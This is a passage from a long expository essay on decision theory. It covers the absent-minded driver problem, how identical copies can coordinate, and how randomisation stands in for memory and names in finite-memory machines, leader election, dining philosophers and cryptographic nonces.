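Dai suggests several reasons why the three authors might have overlooked the simple answer. It may have seemed too obvious to publish, or too unnatural for humans. An approach based on equilibrium would also have come easily to Aumann, a leading game theorist. Dai also notes that they weren't thinking about AI systems, which could rewrite themselves to use any decision theory.

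Dai's disagreement with Aumann and colleagues is fairly narrow. In "The Forgetful Passenger", Aumann and colleagues write that "one should do what one planned to do". They also hold that the driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage. Their test is meant to show why he won't regret the plan at an exit, but Dai doesn't think the plan needs that support.

### Answers other than two-thirds

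In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2023) reject an assumption behind much of this debate, that the driver learns nothing when he reaches an exit. They propose two ways to model what he learns.

The first model changes absent-mindedness to mean failing to notice exits. The driver may miss neither exit, only the first, only the second, or both, and he drives past any exit he misses. If he decides to leave when he sees an exit, he gets home only if he misses the first and notices the second, and he ends up at the motel if he misses both. If each of the four possibilities has probability 1/4, deciding to leave is worth ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25, while deciding to continue is worth 1. Seeing an exit rules out his missing both, which raises the value of leaving to 4/3, so he has no reason to change his mind. More generally, if leaving is better beforehand, it is still better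 after he sees an exit. The model is a consistent account of a driver who sometimes fails to notice exits, but Piccione and Rubinstein's driver notices them all.

The second model keeps their story and divides the journey into two periods. At the start, each of the three possible journeys is equally likely to be in its first or second period. When the driver sees an exit, he can rule out one of the six combinations, the one in which he took the first exit and is now in the second period. Updating on this gives α = 1/(1 + p). Milano and Perea then choose p to maximise the expected payoff given his updated beliefs, which gives 0.53. They accept that 2/3 is best if he must fix his policy in the bar, but hold that 0.53 is rational if he chooses on the road.

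They support this with a betting argument. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 has a 2/3 chance of avoiding the disastrous area. In the bar, he will therefore accept a bet that wins $12 if he avoids the area and loses $22 if he doesn't. If he still uses the 2/3 figure at an exit, he will also accept a bet at each exit that loses $10 if he avoids the area and wins $21 if he doesn't. Together, these bets lose him money either way. If he avoids the area, he wins $12 and loses $10 twice, a net loss of $8. If he doesn't, he loses $22 and wins $21, a net loss of $1.

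Milano and Perea prove that a driver who judges each bet separately can escape such losses only by updating as they recommend. Here, he must raise the probability he assigns to avoiding the area from 2/3 to 4/5 when he sees an exit. The proof is about beliefs and doesn't favour any particular p, so a driver who keeps to p = 2/3 and bets using 4/5 is just as safe. As with the passenger's tickets, the bets show what probability to use when someone offers a bet at every exit, but not that he should maximise the average over exits when he receives only one payoff per journey.

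Rabinowicz (2003), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, agrees that the driver's situation changes on the road, even though the driver expected it to. At an exit, the driver realises that he may already have passed one, so he may no longer be able to carry out his strategy at both. But Rabinowicz thinks the danger that the driver will abandon his plan is only apparent.

Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, traces the disagreement to two questions: whether the driver follows evidential or causal decision theory, and how he divides his belief between the exits. The second question also arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and forgets any earlier waking. "Thirders" give weight to each occasion, as in the formula α = 1/(1 + p). "Halfers" keep the initial probability of each journey and divide it among the exits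 on that journey. At p = 2/3, thirders put the probability of being at the first exit at 3/5 and halfers at 2/3.

Evidential thirders arrive at 0.53, while causal thirders can reach 2/3 by following Aumann, Hart and Perry. In the 2008 draft, Schwarz argued that halfers who follow evidential decision theory face no paradox. At an exit, they assign the three destinations the same probabilities as they did in the bar, so the expected payoff is V(p) and the best choice is still 2/3.

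But halfers must then hold an odd belief about the coin. Suppose the driver uses a coin that tells him to continue two-thirds of the time, and then learns that he is at the first exit. If he is a halfer, he must assign a probability of only 1/2 to the coin telling him to continue, although he knows how it is weighted and hasn't tossed it yet.

For halfers who follow causal decision theory, even a coin may not settle the matter. Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, makes home worth 1 and everything else 0, so that the best plan is to toss a fair coin at each exit, which gets the driver home a quarter of the time. At an exit, a causal halfer reasons as follows:

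- With probability 3/8, he is at the first exit and the coin would tell him to leave at the second. Continuing now would get him home. As a halfer he gives the coin only a 1/3 probability of telling him to continue, so tossing it adds 1/8 to his chance of getting home.
- With probability 1/4, he is at the second exit. Tossing the coin gets him home half the time, which adds another 1/8.
- With the remaining probability of 3/8, he is at the first exit and the coin would tell him to continue at the second, so he can't get home whatever he does now.

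Tossing the coin is worth 1/4 and continuing for certain is worth 3/8, so he prefers not to toss. But once he has decided to continue at every exit, he expects never to get home, so any chance of leaving looks better. Changing the coin's bias doesn't help. A thirder who tosses a fair coin doesn't have this problem, because he gives probability 2/3 to being at the first exit, so continuing and leaving each have a 1/3 chance of getting him home. The instability therefore counts more against combining halfing with causal decision theory than against using a coin.

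A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of the problem argued that both camps are trying to assign a probability to something that isn't an event, because an event must be either true or false in each run of the problem. "I am at the first exit and not the second" doesn't qualify, since on some journeys the driver is at both, one after the other. "I reach an exit" is an event, but it is true on every journey, so learning it gives the driver no reason to change the plan.

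Piccione and Rubinstein considered a related objection. In Leonard Savage's standard theory, the state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent does, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first. Despite both objections, the passenger still needs α to work out that a ticket on sale at every exit is worth $33.33. For that purpose, α can be the proportion of exits reached over many journeys that are first exits, and a driver can accept that figure without using it to choose p.

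## What a coin can and cannot do in place of an observation

An absent-minded driver who could see which exit he had reached would not need to randomise. In the comments on *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky's post against randomising, one commenter suggests that randomising can serve as a general substitute for memory and gives the driver as an example. The commenter was probably Dai, whom a reader credited with a similar hint in 2012, when MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Worse Than Random* reopened discussion of the post. Another commenter replies that a coin plays the same role as observations do in UDT1.0. Both let a fixed policy take different actions in different places, although a coin "doesn't tell you which is which".

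### Two copies without numbers

Another comment on *Worse Than Random* provides a good test of this claim. It describes Dai's game without the numbers assigned to the copies. Each copy says "zero" or "one", equivalent to choosing A or B, and each gets $10 if their answers differ.

With numbers, each copy gets $10. Without them, as in Garrabrant's game, the copies get nothing from a deterministic policy or a shared coin. If each copy flips its own fair coin, they win half the time and get an average of $5 each.

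A copy that has a number should not also toss a coin. If even one copy ignores its number and tosses a fair coin, the two copies' choices differ only half the time, whatever the other copy does, and the expected winnings fall from $10 to $5.

The fact that the numbers differ is not enough to explain why they help. Suppose Omega deals each copy one card from the same shuffled pack of 52. The two cards are certain to differ, but each copy sees only its own, so a policy has to divide the whole pack into cards that mean A and cards that mean B. The best division is equal, such as A on red and B on black. Once one copy has its card, 26 of the other 51 cards are of the opposite colour, so the copies win with probability 26/51, or about 51%, which is barely better than tossing coins.

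With a pack of four cards, two of each colour, the copies' chance of winning rises to 2/3, and with one red card and one black card they always win. The numbers 1 and 2 work well because each copy knows these are the only two labels in use, and the policy can assign a different action to each. A long serial number would also be unique, but it would be almost useless to a copy that didn't know the other's.

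### What each signal is worth to the driver

In the copies' game, it doesn't matter which copy chooses A. The driver's problem is less forgiving, because he has to continue at the first exit and leave at the second. If he does the reverse, he ends up in the disastrous area. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, getting home is worth 4, and the motel is worth 1. One can work out how well he does with different signals:

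- **No signal and no coin.** He continues at both exits, which is worth 1.
- **A shared coin.** If he tosses a coin in the bar and uses the result at both exits, he either leaves at the first exit or goes on to the motel. These are worth 0 and 1, so he does best to ignore the coin and continue, which is worth 1.
- **A private fair coin.** If he tosses a coin at each exit and leaves on heads, he gets home a quarter of the time and reaches the motel a quarter of the time. This is worth ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25.
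- **The best private coin.** He leaves with probability 1/3 at each exit, which is worth 4/3.
- **Two labels in random order.** One exit has a red sign and the other a blue one, and either is equally likely to come first. If he leaves at the red sign, half the time he leaves too early and half the time he gets home, so the policy is worth 2.
- **The true location.** With signs reading "first exit" and "second exit", he gets home every time, which is worth 4.

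He can't improve on 2 by adding a coin to the coloured signs. If he continues with probability r at red and b at blue, the policy is worth

2r + 2b − 3rb.

For any fixed b, this value changes at a constant rate as r changes, so it is highest when r is 0 or 1. The same holds for b when r is fixed. No randomised policy therefore beats the best of the four deterministic policies, which is worth 2. Gilboa's pair of agents also get 2 when one always leaves and the other always continues. Knowing which agent it is gives each one the same information as a coloured sign would.

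In another version of the copies' game, a particular copy must choose A. Suppose one copy is in a north room and the other is in a south room, and each gets $10 only if the north copy chooses A and the south copy chooses B. If each copy uses a private coin that selects A with probability p, they win with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

| What each instance has | Copies, any difference wins | Copies, north must choose A | Driver |
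|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | 1 |
| A shared coin | $0 | $0 | 1 |
| A private fair coin | $5 | $2.50 | 1.25 |
| The best private coin | $5 | $2.50 | 4/3 |
| Two labels in random order | $10 | $5 | 2 |
| The true location | $10 | $10 | 4 |

An observation can make a policy's instances act differently, and it can match each action to the place where it is needed. To see how much of this a coin can do, suppose the driver prepares a separate coin toss for each exit. He gets home only if the tosses tell him to continue at the first exit and turn off at the second. With fair coins, the two instructions differ half the time, and half of those times they are in the right order. With coloured signs, they always differ but are in the right order only half the time. With the true location, they always differ and are in the right order.

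Changing the bias of the coin changes how often the two instructions differ, but not how often they are in the right order when they do. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of "continue, then leave" is p(1 − p) and the chance of "leave, then continue" is (1 − p)p, so the two orders are equally likely for every p. To make one order more likely, he would have to use a different bias at each exit, which would require knowing which exit he was at.

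The commenter's comparison is right if "the same role" doesn't mean "equally well". In Dai's game it doesn't matter that a coin can't match actions to places, and the copies lose only because their tosses sometimes agree. Both limitations lower the driver's expected payoff. Signs that are certain to differ would raise it from 4/3 to 2, and knowing their order would raise it to 4.

### A signal that is sometimes wrong

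Most real observations fall between a coin and a reliable sign. Suppose the driver has a display that reads "first" or "second" at each exit and is correct with probability q, with independent errors at the two exits. At q = 1/2 the display is a private fair coin, and at q = 1 it gives the true location. If q is below 1/2, he can reverse the readings, so we need to consider only q ≥ 1/2.

If he continues on "first" and leaves on "second", he passes the first exit with probability q. He then leaves at the second with probability q and misses it with probability 1 − q. The policy is worth

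4q² + q(1 − q) = q + 3q².

This is 1.25 at q = 1/2, the same as for a fair coin. But a fair coin makes him leave too often, since the best private coin has him leave only a third of the time. At low accuracy he can therefore do better by tossing an extra coin when the reading is "second" and sometimes continuing anyway.

Suppose he ignores "second" with a small probability t. This helps when the display wrongly reads "second" at the first exit, which happens with probability 1 − q. Instead of getting 0, he continues to the second exit, where he can expect 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q. It hurts when he has passed the first exit and the display correctly reads "second", which happens with probability q². He then gets 1 instead of 4. For each unit of t, the net gain is initially

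(1 − q)(1 + 3q) − 3q² = 1 + 2q − 6q².

This is positive when q is below (1 + √7)/6, or about 0.608, and negative above it. As t grows, the gain per unit only shrinks, because he becomes more likely to miss both exits. So once the display is right more than about 61% of the time, he should simply obey it. Below that, the best value of t is

t = (1 + 2q − 6q²) / (6q(1 − q)).

He should never leave on "first", because continuing for certain on that reading is better at every accuracy from 1/2 up.

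| Accuracy of the display | How often to ignore "second" | Value of the journey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 55% | 19% | 1.48 |
| 60% | 3% | 1.68 |
| 66.7% | Never | 2.00 |
| 80% | Never | 2.72 |
| 90% | Never | 3.33 |
| 100% | Never | 4.00 |

A display that is right two-thirds of the time is worth exactly as much as the coloured signs. He gets home 44% of the time with the display, compared with 50% with the signs. But 22% of the time the display reads "first" at both exits and he reaches the motel, which he never does with the signs.

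The threshold of 61% depends on the driver's payoffs. Suppose each of Dai's copies sees its number through a fault that shows the wrong one with probability 1 − q, independently of the other. Under "A on 1, B on 2", they choose differently if both numbers are right or both are wrong, so they win with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

This is 50% at q = 1/2 and 82% at q = 0.9. The copies should follow their numbers at any accuracy above 1/2. They never need an extra coin, because an uninformative number works as a fair coin, which is the best coin for their game. The driver needs an extra coin at low accuracy because the best coin for him isn't fair.

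The value of a signal depends on how its errors are related as well as on its accuracy. Suppose the driver could have one of three displays, each of which is right half the time at each exit and so gives him no evidence about which exit he is at. The first picks a reading at random and keeps it for the whole journey. It works as a shared coin, so he can get only 1 from it. The second picks a fresh reading at each exit and is worth 1.25 if he always obeys it. The third always gives different readings at the two exits, but half the time it gives them in the wrong order. It works like the coloured signs and is worth 2.

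### One volunteer among many

With more than two copies, a coin is an even worse substitute for an observation. Suppose there are n ≥ 2 copies, and they succeed only if exactly one of them acts. For example, they might have to press a button that jams if more than one of them presses it. If the copies are numbered from 1 to n, the policy "act if you are number 1" always succeeds. Without numbers, a deterministic policy makes them all act or all refrain, so it always fails.

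If each copy acts with probability p, the chance that a particular copy acts alone is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. There are n copies, so the chance of success is

np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is highest at p = 1/n, so that on average one copy acts. The chance of success is then

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹.

With two copies, the chance that exactly one acts is 1/2, as in Dai's game. This chance falls as the number of copies grows, but never below 1/e, or about 37%. In a very large group, no copy acts about 37% of the time, and more than one acts about 26% of the time.

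The chance stays this high because only one copy has to act differently from the rest. Suppose instead that the n copies must cover n different tasks, taking one each. The best private randomisation gives each task equal probability. The copies can then choose in nⁿ equally likely ways, n! of which cover all the tasks, so the chance of success is n!/nⁿ.

| Copies | Exactly one must act | Every task must have one copy |
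|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 44% | 22% |
| 5 | 41% | 4% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 38% | 0.000002% |

Observing numbers would raise every entry in the table to 100%. A coin can therefore be a tolerable substitute for them when one volunteer is enough, but hopeless when everybody needs a different role.

In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter popularised a version of the volunteer problem known as the Platonia dilemma. An eccentric trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, offering a billion dollars to whoever replies by telegram, provided that exactly one of them does. They may not discuss the offer with one another. If they all reason alike without randomising, they all reply or all stay silent, and nobody wins. But if each rolls a twenty-sided die and replies only if it lands on a particular face, there is a 37.7% chance that exactly one person replies.

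Unlike Dai's copies, the thinkers have different interests, because only the person who replies gets the money. With the dice, each has about a 1.9% chance of winning, worth $18.9 million on average. Someone who is sure that the other nineteen will roll their dice can raise their own chance to 37.7%, worth $377 million, by replying without rolling. If all twenty do this, they get nothing. So the dice work only if each thinker treats the choice as one that all twenty are making, a way of reasoning that Hofstadter called superrationality.

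If the copies all want the button pressed and don't care who presses it, they don't face this temptation, because when the others each act with probability 1/n, the group's chance of success is the same whether the remaining copy acts or refrains. Numbering the thinkers would remove the temptation from Hofstadter's problem too. If everyone expects number 1 to reply, nobody else can gain by replying. Before they learn their numbers, each thinker has a 5% chance of the billion, worth $50 million on average, compared with $18.9 million if they all use dice.

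### Splitting up and hiding

People more often recommend randomising to stop an opponent from predicting what you will do. In the discussion MinibearRex started, one reader quoted a comparison of randomness to poison: "it can benefit you, but only if you use it on others". Another answered that if your memory is imperfect, as the driver's is, your past and future selves count as others.

The answer explains why a single person might need a coin, but it blurs the difference between hiding from someone and splitting up with them to do different things. Hofstadter (1985), in *Sanity and Survival*, describes a contest that involved hiding. He wrote a program for a game in which each side picks a number from 1 to 5, and the program looked for patterns in its opponent's play. A rival named Jon used game theory to weight each number from the payoffs alone. Hofstadter's program never found a pattern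 in Jon's choices, and the two more or less tied.

Jon could have drawn all the numbers beforehand and kept the list secret, and Hofstadter's program would have done no better. But if two copies in Dai's game both had the same list, it would be useless to them, since they would choose alike every time. The copies don't need secrecy, and would do better if each could see the other's coin, because whenever the coins differed, the copy with heads could choose A and the copy with tails could choose B.

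### Random choice as a response to a signal

Game theorists have also questioned whether people who appear to randomise really do. In an equilibrium with mixed strategies, players are indifferent between their actions, like the copies searching for the dog, so they have no reason to use the exact probabilities the equilibrium requires. In 1973 John Harsanyi proposed a solution, now called purification, in which the apparent randomness comes from small differences in what players want.

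Suppose each of the unnumbered copies has a slight whim for or against A, worth at most a few cents, which the other copy can't see. The whims are independent and as likely to favour A as B. If the other copy chooses A half the time, both options are worth $5 apart from the whim, so each copy should choose A if its whim favours A and B otherwise. Each copy then has a definite reason for its choice and doesn't need a coin, but the choices look random to anyone who can't see the whims, and the copies still win half the time. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games, every mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria of this kind as the whims become smaller.

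The driver can use whims in the same way. Suppose that at each exit he feels a fresh urge, which makes leaving there better or worse for him by some amount between −0.1 and 0.1, with every amount equally likely. His best policy is to leave only when the urge to leave is strong enough. If he sets the cut-off so that he continues with probability p, he gains an average of 0.1 × p(1 − p) from his urges at each exit he reaches. He reaches 1 + p exits on average, so the policy is worth

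4p − 3p² + 0.1 × p(1 − p)(1 + p).

This is highest at p ≈ 0.661, close to the 2/3 he would use with a die. The smaller the urges, the closer the best p is to 2/3. But he needs a new urge at each exit, independent of the other. If he is in the same mood at both exits, the mood works as a shared coin, and he should continue regardless of his mood.

Under purification, a private observation with almost no bearing on the problem can replace a coin. It separates the copies no better than a coin does, because the copies' observations are independent. To do better, the copies need correlated signals. Aumann gave a general account of such signals in 1974.

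In Aumann's model, a device randomly picks a combination of actions, one for each player, and privately recommends to each player their own action. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from their recommendation while the others follow theirs. An ordinary mixed equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent, as they would be if each player had a private coin. In Dai's game, the device could always recommend A to one copy and B to the other, and the copies would win regardless of which one received A.

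Correlated signals can also help players whose interests differ. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. If both wait, each gets 6. If only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go, they crash and each gets 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each waits with probability 2/3. Each gets about 4.67 on average, and they crash one time in nine.

Now suppose a device picks one of three combinations with equal probability: both wait, only the first driver goes, or only the second goes. It tells each driver only their own move. A driver told to go knows that the other will wait, so going is worth 7 and waiting is worth 6. A driver told to wait thinks the other is equally likely to wait or go. Waiting is then worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going is worth 7/2 = 3.5, so this driver also follows the recommendation. They never crash, and each gets 5 on average.

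This works only if the recommendations stay private. If a driver who was about to wait learned that the other would also wait, they would go instead, to get 7 rather than 6. Two copies choosing a single policy for both drivers wouldn't need the device. "Always wait" gives each of them 6, while sending one copy across first gives them an average of 4.5, so neither a coin nor a label would help.

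## Randomness in place of memory and names

The commenter who suggested that randomising can replace memory gave two examples from cryptography besides the absent-minded driver, but couldn't explain why it works. By then statisticians and computer scientists had spent decades on two closely related problems: how randomising can help a machine with too little memory, and how it can help several identical machines without names.

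### A machine with two states

Suppose a machine watches a coin and has to guess whether it lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. Both are equally likely beforehand. A machine with enough memory would count the tails, but this one has only two states, "99" and "90", and its state is both its current guess and its only memory. Its state after each toss depends only on its previous state and how the coin landed.

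Tails is ten times as likely with the 90% coin, so the machine should start in "99" and move to "90" when it sees tails. It is harder to decide what the machine should do in "90" when it sees heads. If it always goes back to "99", its guess depends only on the last toss, and is right 99% of the time with the 99% coin but only 10% of the time with the 90% coin. If it never goes back, it does well at first, but eventually even the 99% coin lands tails, and then the machine is stuck on the wrong guess.

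Icard describes a third machine, which goes back with a probability of only about 1/30 each time it sees heads.

| Tosses so far | Always goes back | Never goes back | Goes back about once in 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54.5% | 85% | 79% |
| 50 | 54.5% | 80% | 78% |
| 100 | 54.5% | 68% | 77% |
| 200 | 54.5% | 57% | 77% |
| 500 | 54.5% | 50% | 77% |

The random step works because the machine spends different lengths of time in each state, depending on the coin. With the 99% coin, it stays in "99" for about 100 tosses before it sees tails, then takes about 30 tosses to get back. It is therefore right for about 100 tosses in every 130. With the 90% coin, it leaves "99" after about 10 tosses and takes about 33 to return, so it is right for about 33 tosses in every 43. Both proportions are 77%. The exact probability of going back is

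√[(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.9)] ≈ 0.034,

which makes the two kinds of error equally common.

A deterministic machine could also wait for about 30 heads before going back, but it would need a separate state for each one it counted. With two states, it can't distinguish the first heads after a tails from the thirtieth, so it must respond to both in the same way, just as the driver must at his two exits. A random step makes a two-state machine wait roughly the right length of time without counting. Picking one of the deterministic machines at random before the first toss would not help, since after 200 tosses neither is right more than 57% of the time.

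For the first 58 tosses, the machine that never goes back does better than the randomised one, because the 99% coin probably hasn't landed tails yet. Randomising helps when the data go on for much longer than the machine can keep track of.

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out the theory behind this example. With m states and a random step, the long-run probability of error can come as close as one likes to

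1 / (1 + γ^((m − 1)/2)),

but never below it. Here γ measures how easy the coins are to tell apart, and equals (0.99/0.9) × (0.1/0.01) = 11. Two states give the 77% in the table, three give nearly 92%, and four give just over 97%.

### How much memory a coin saves

Randomisation can save arbitrarily large amounts of memory. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any number of states there are problems in which every deterministic machine of that size does barely better than chance, while a randomised machine with two states is almost always right.

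A year later, however, *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) showed that the saving is limited within any one problem. For each problem there is a fixed number b such that a deterministic machine with b extra bits of memory makes fewer errors than the best randomised machine, however much memory the randomised machine has. If both machines have plenty of memory, b bits are a negligible fraction of it. The two results are compatible because b can be arbitrarily large if the problem is hard enough. Each extra bit also doubles the number of states, so b extra bits can multiply the number of states by a very large factor. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (Berg, 2020) compares how fast errors become rarer as states are added to each kind of machine, and finds that the ratio between the two rates can be unbounded.

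These results are relevant to a remark by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which Icard quotes. Jaynes held that for every randomised way of doing something, there is a non-random way that gets better results from the same data but requires more thinking. Yudkowsky's "randomness hath no power" is a similar claim.

Icard accepts that randomising is often just a stopgap for someone who lacks time to think. But he argues that limited memory justifies it even for an agent that is otherwise ideal, with a sensible prior and unlimited time to work out the best plan. Such an agent may still have to carry out its plan with a fixed number of memory states, and the best plan it can carry out may include a random step. In that case, the agent could do better only if it had more memory.

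For Jaynes's remark to hold in such cases, "more thinking" would have to include more memory, because no amount of thought will help the two-state machine remember how many heads it has seen. By Hellman's theorem, a fixed amount of extra memory is enough in any given problem, so someone who can easily add it may not need to randomise.

Another of Icard's examples is less convincing. A restaurant owner wants to know how many different customers came in during the year, but can't keep a list. A standard method uses a formula to assign each customer a random number between 0 and 1, always giving the same person the same number. The owner remembers only the lowest number so far, Z, and estimates the total as 1/Z. Repeat visits don't affect Z, and the more different customers come, the lower it tends to be. No deterministic method with so little memory gives a close estimate for every possible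 sequence of customers. But the owner makes the random choice only once, when picking the formula. An owner with a prior over sequences of customers could work out which formula does best on average and use it. Randomness here protects against an unlucky sequence of customers, whereas the two-state machine needs fresh randomness every time it sees heads.

### Thirty-five stop signs

Icard also extends his stop-sign example to a journey with 35 signs. Running a sign still costs 2 on average, but each stop now does more damage to the car than the last, so K stops cost 1.1ᴷ in total.

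If the driver always stops, the cost is 1.1³⁵, or about 28.1. If he never stops, it is about 71. The best plan is to run any three of the signs and stop at the other 32, for a cost of

3 × 2 + 1.1³² ≈ 27.1.

To follow this plan, he has to keep count. If he remembers nothing about earlier signs, he can instead run each one with probability s. Each sign then multiplies the average cost of stopping by 1.1 − 0.1s, so his expected cost is

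70s + (1.1 − 0.1s)³⁵.

Icard suggests s = 0.1, which gives about 27.4. The optimum is about 0.08 and is hardly any better. The coin therefore saves the driver about 0.7 of the 1.0 he could have saved by counting. He loses the rest because the number of signs he runs varies from journey to journey.

If exactly three of the signs had yellow posts, he could also save the full amount without counting by adopting the policy "run the signs with yellow posts". It doesn't matter which three he runs, so he doesn't need to learn his location from the colour.

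In the comments on *Worse Than Random*, a reader describes a practical version of this problem. A program saves copies of web pages from an alphabetical list that grows faster than the program can work through it. If it always took the first page on the list, it might never reach those near the end. Remembering which sites it had recently visited would spread its work more evenly, but the memory would have to survive frequent crashes. The reader had it pick pages at random instead, because the benefit of a memory didn't justify a more complicated program.

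Animals may do something similar. Icard reports a 1993 experiment by Armando Machado in which pigeons pecked a left or a right key and got more food the more evenly they used every possible sequence of a given length. For single pecks, the best method is to alternate, and for pairs it is to repeat LLRR. The pigeons learned both, but none found the best method for sequences of three, which is to repeat LLLRLRRR. Almost all of them ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from coin tosses.

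Remembering the last two pecks isn't enough to follow the eight-peck pattern, because two left pecks are sometimes followed by another left and sometimes by a right. But choosing each peck by a coin flip produces all eight three-peck sequences equally often in the long run. The experiment fits Icard's account, but he acknowledges that the pattern is also hard to discover, so memory may not have been the pigeons' only difficulty.

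### Electing a leader among identical processors

Names distinguish machines from one another, just as memory distinguishes occasions. Computer scientists study what machines can do without names through leader election, a problem in which a network of processors must choose exactly one leader. Identical processors also occur in practice. Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* gives the examples of Lego Mindstorms chips, which have no identities, and FireWire connections, where sending identities would use too many resources.

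In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that identical processors arranged in a ring can't elect a leader deterministically, a result that Aspnes, in *Leader election*, calls a classic. Suppose all the processors start in the same state, run the same program and act in step. In each round, they all send the same message, receive the same message and do the same calculation, so they end up in the same state again. If one of them ever declares itself leader, all the others do so at the same moment, however many rounds have passed.

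Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, solve the problem by giving each processor its own source of random numbers. Every processor knows the size of the ring, n, and all of them start out active. A round with a active processors goes as follows:

1. Each active processor becomes a candidate with probability 1/a.
2. Each candidate sends a signal, called a pebble, around the ring. The other processors pass it on, and it gets back to its sender after n steps.
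3. Every processor counts the pebbles, and so learns how many candidates there are.
4. If there is exactly one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay active for the next round. If there are none, the same processors try again.

With four processors, the first round produces one candidate 42% of the time, none 32% of the time and several 26% of the time. Four unnumbered volunteers would have the same 42% chance, but the processors can try again after a failure. They need 2.24 rounds on average. In a very large ring, repeating the first round until it succeeded would take about 2.72 rounds on average. Dropping the processors that didn't become candidates reduces this to 2.44.

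Itai and Rodeh also describe a faster method, in which every processor uses the whole pattern of pebbles. Each one sends a pebble with probability 1/n and records the steps at which pebbles go past. The processors all record the same circular pattern, but from different starting points. If no two records are alike, the random choices have made the ring look different from each position, and each processor can use its record as a name. The processors can then agree that the leader is the one whose record comes first in dictionary order, even if it didn't send a pebble itself. In a large ring this takes about 1.58 rounds on average.

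Fokkink points out that once there is a leader, it can arrange for all the processors to get names. So the processors need to flip coins only at the beginning, and can run deterministic programs from then on.

This works because the processors can tell when a round has failed, which requires knowing roughly how many of them there are. Itai and Rodeh prove that processors that know nothing about the size of the ring can't reliably work it out and then stop. In a long enough ring, some stretch of processors will almost certainly make the same random draws as a small ring would, receive the same messages and conclude that they are the small ring. Knowing the size to within a factor of two is enough to avoid this problem.

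### The dining philosophers

Identical processors can also block each other when they share equipment. In a standard example by Edsger Dijkstra, philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat but can pick up only one at a time. If they all pick up the left one at once, nobody can get the right one. If they then all put their chopsticks down and keep trying again in step, they will never eat.

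Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, prove that no deterministic program can prevent deadlock among the dining philosophers if they are identical, start in the same state and have no central coordinator. In the proof, the philosophers take turns, each making one small step per round. Since they start in the same state, they are in the same state again after every round, so either they all eat at once, which is impossible, or none of them eats.

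In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, a hungry philosopher tosses a coin to choose the left or right chopstick, waits until it is free and picks it up. If the other chopstick is free, the philosopher eats. Otherwise the philosopher puts the first one down and tosses again. The probability that everyone stays hungry forever is zero, even if an opponent who has seen all the tosses so far decides who moves next. One philosopher may still starve while others eat, and Lehmann and Rabin give a more elaborate method to prevent that.

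PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers* reports a proof by Lynch, Saias and Segala that if hungry philosophers never wait more than one unit of time for their turn, someone starts eating within 13 units with probability at least 1/8. The chance that nobody has eaten after 130 units is at most (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%. In *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, Herescu and Palamidessi (2001) show that these algorithms can fail when the chopsticks connect the philosophers in ways other than around a round table, and propose an algorithm based on random priorities.

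In both problems, the coins must be private, as in the copies' game.

### Nonces and keys

The commenter's first cryptographic example is the nonce, a number that the sender attaches to an encrypted message and must never use twice with the same key. In AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method, repeating a nonce can expose messages and let an attacker forge them. A counter never repeats, but the device has to store the last number it used. If its owner restores it from an earlier backup, it will reuse old numbers. Gueron (2026), in *DNDK-GCM*, notes that keeping counters is often burdensome or prone to error, so many systems pick nonces at random instead.

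Several devices may also share a key. The deterministic method then makes each nonce from a device identifier and a message count. A random nonce replaces both the identifier, which serves as a name, and the count, which serves as a memory.

But random nonces have to be longer. A standard nonce has 96 bits, so a counter could in principle number 2⁹⁶ messages. If the sender picks nonces at random, the chance of a repeat among Q messages is at most about Q²/2⁹⁷. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore limits a key to 2³² random nonces, or about 4.3 billion, which keeps the chance of a repeat to roughly one in 8.6 billion. For a new version of the method, NIST has proposed nonces of 192 bits and asked whether a limit of 2⁶⁴ messages would be enough.

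The commenter's other example is a search for a secret key by many computers. A central server can give each computer a different part of the list of possible keys, or each computer can pick parts at random. Damien (1995), in *SSL trouble*, compared the two methods on a mailing list whose members were running such a search. As with Yudkowsky's combination lock, searching at random doubles the expected number of tries, from half the list to the whole list.

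Damien thought this was a good trade. The server was so overloaded that computers worked at most half the time, so the random search might even be faster. It was also harder to sabotage. With a server, someone could falsely claim to have searched a section, or find the key and report that it wasn't there, and nobody else would look in that section again. In a random search, the others keep searching regardless, so a saboteur does no more harm than someone who doesn't take part. Another message on the list, *Re: Pre-allocating key segments* (1995), quotes a compromise in which a computer picks a section at random only when it can't reach the server.

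Most of the extra work comes from the lack of coordination between the computers, not from each one's lack of memory. Suppose k computers each go through the list in their own random order, never trying the same key twice. On average, the first to find the right key has tried 1/(k + 1) of the list, so their attempts add up to k/(k + 1) of the list's length. This is half for one computer, the same as with a server, two-thirds for two, and 99% for a hundred. A hundred computers therefore save almost no work by remembering their own attempts.

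### Copies that get only one try

The processors' problem has the same structure as the copies'. In a ring of two, the first round of an election succeeds half the time, which is also how often Dai's copies win without their numbers. The processors eventually succeed with probability 1, but the copies don't, because their game has three limiting features that engineers can usually change.

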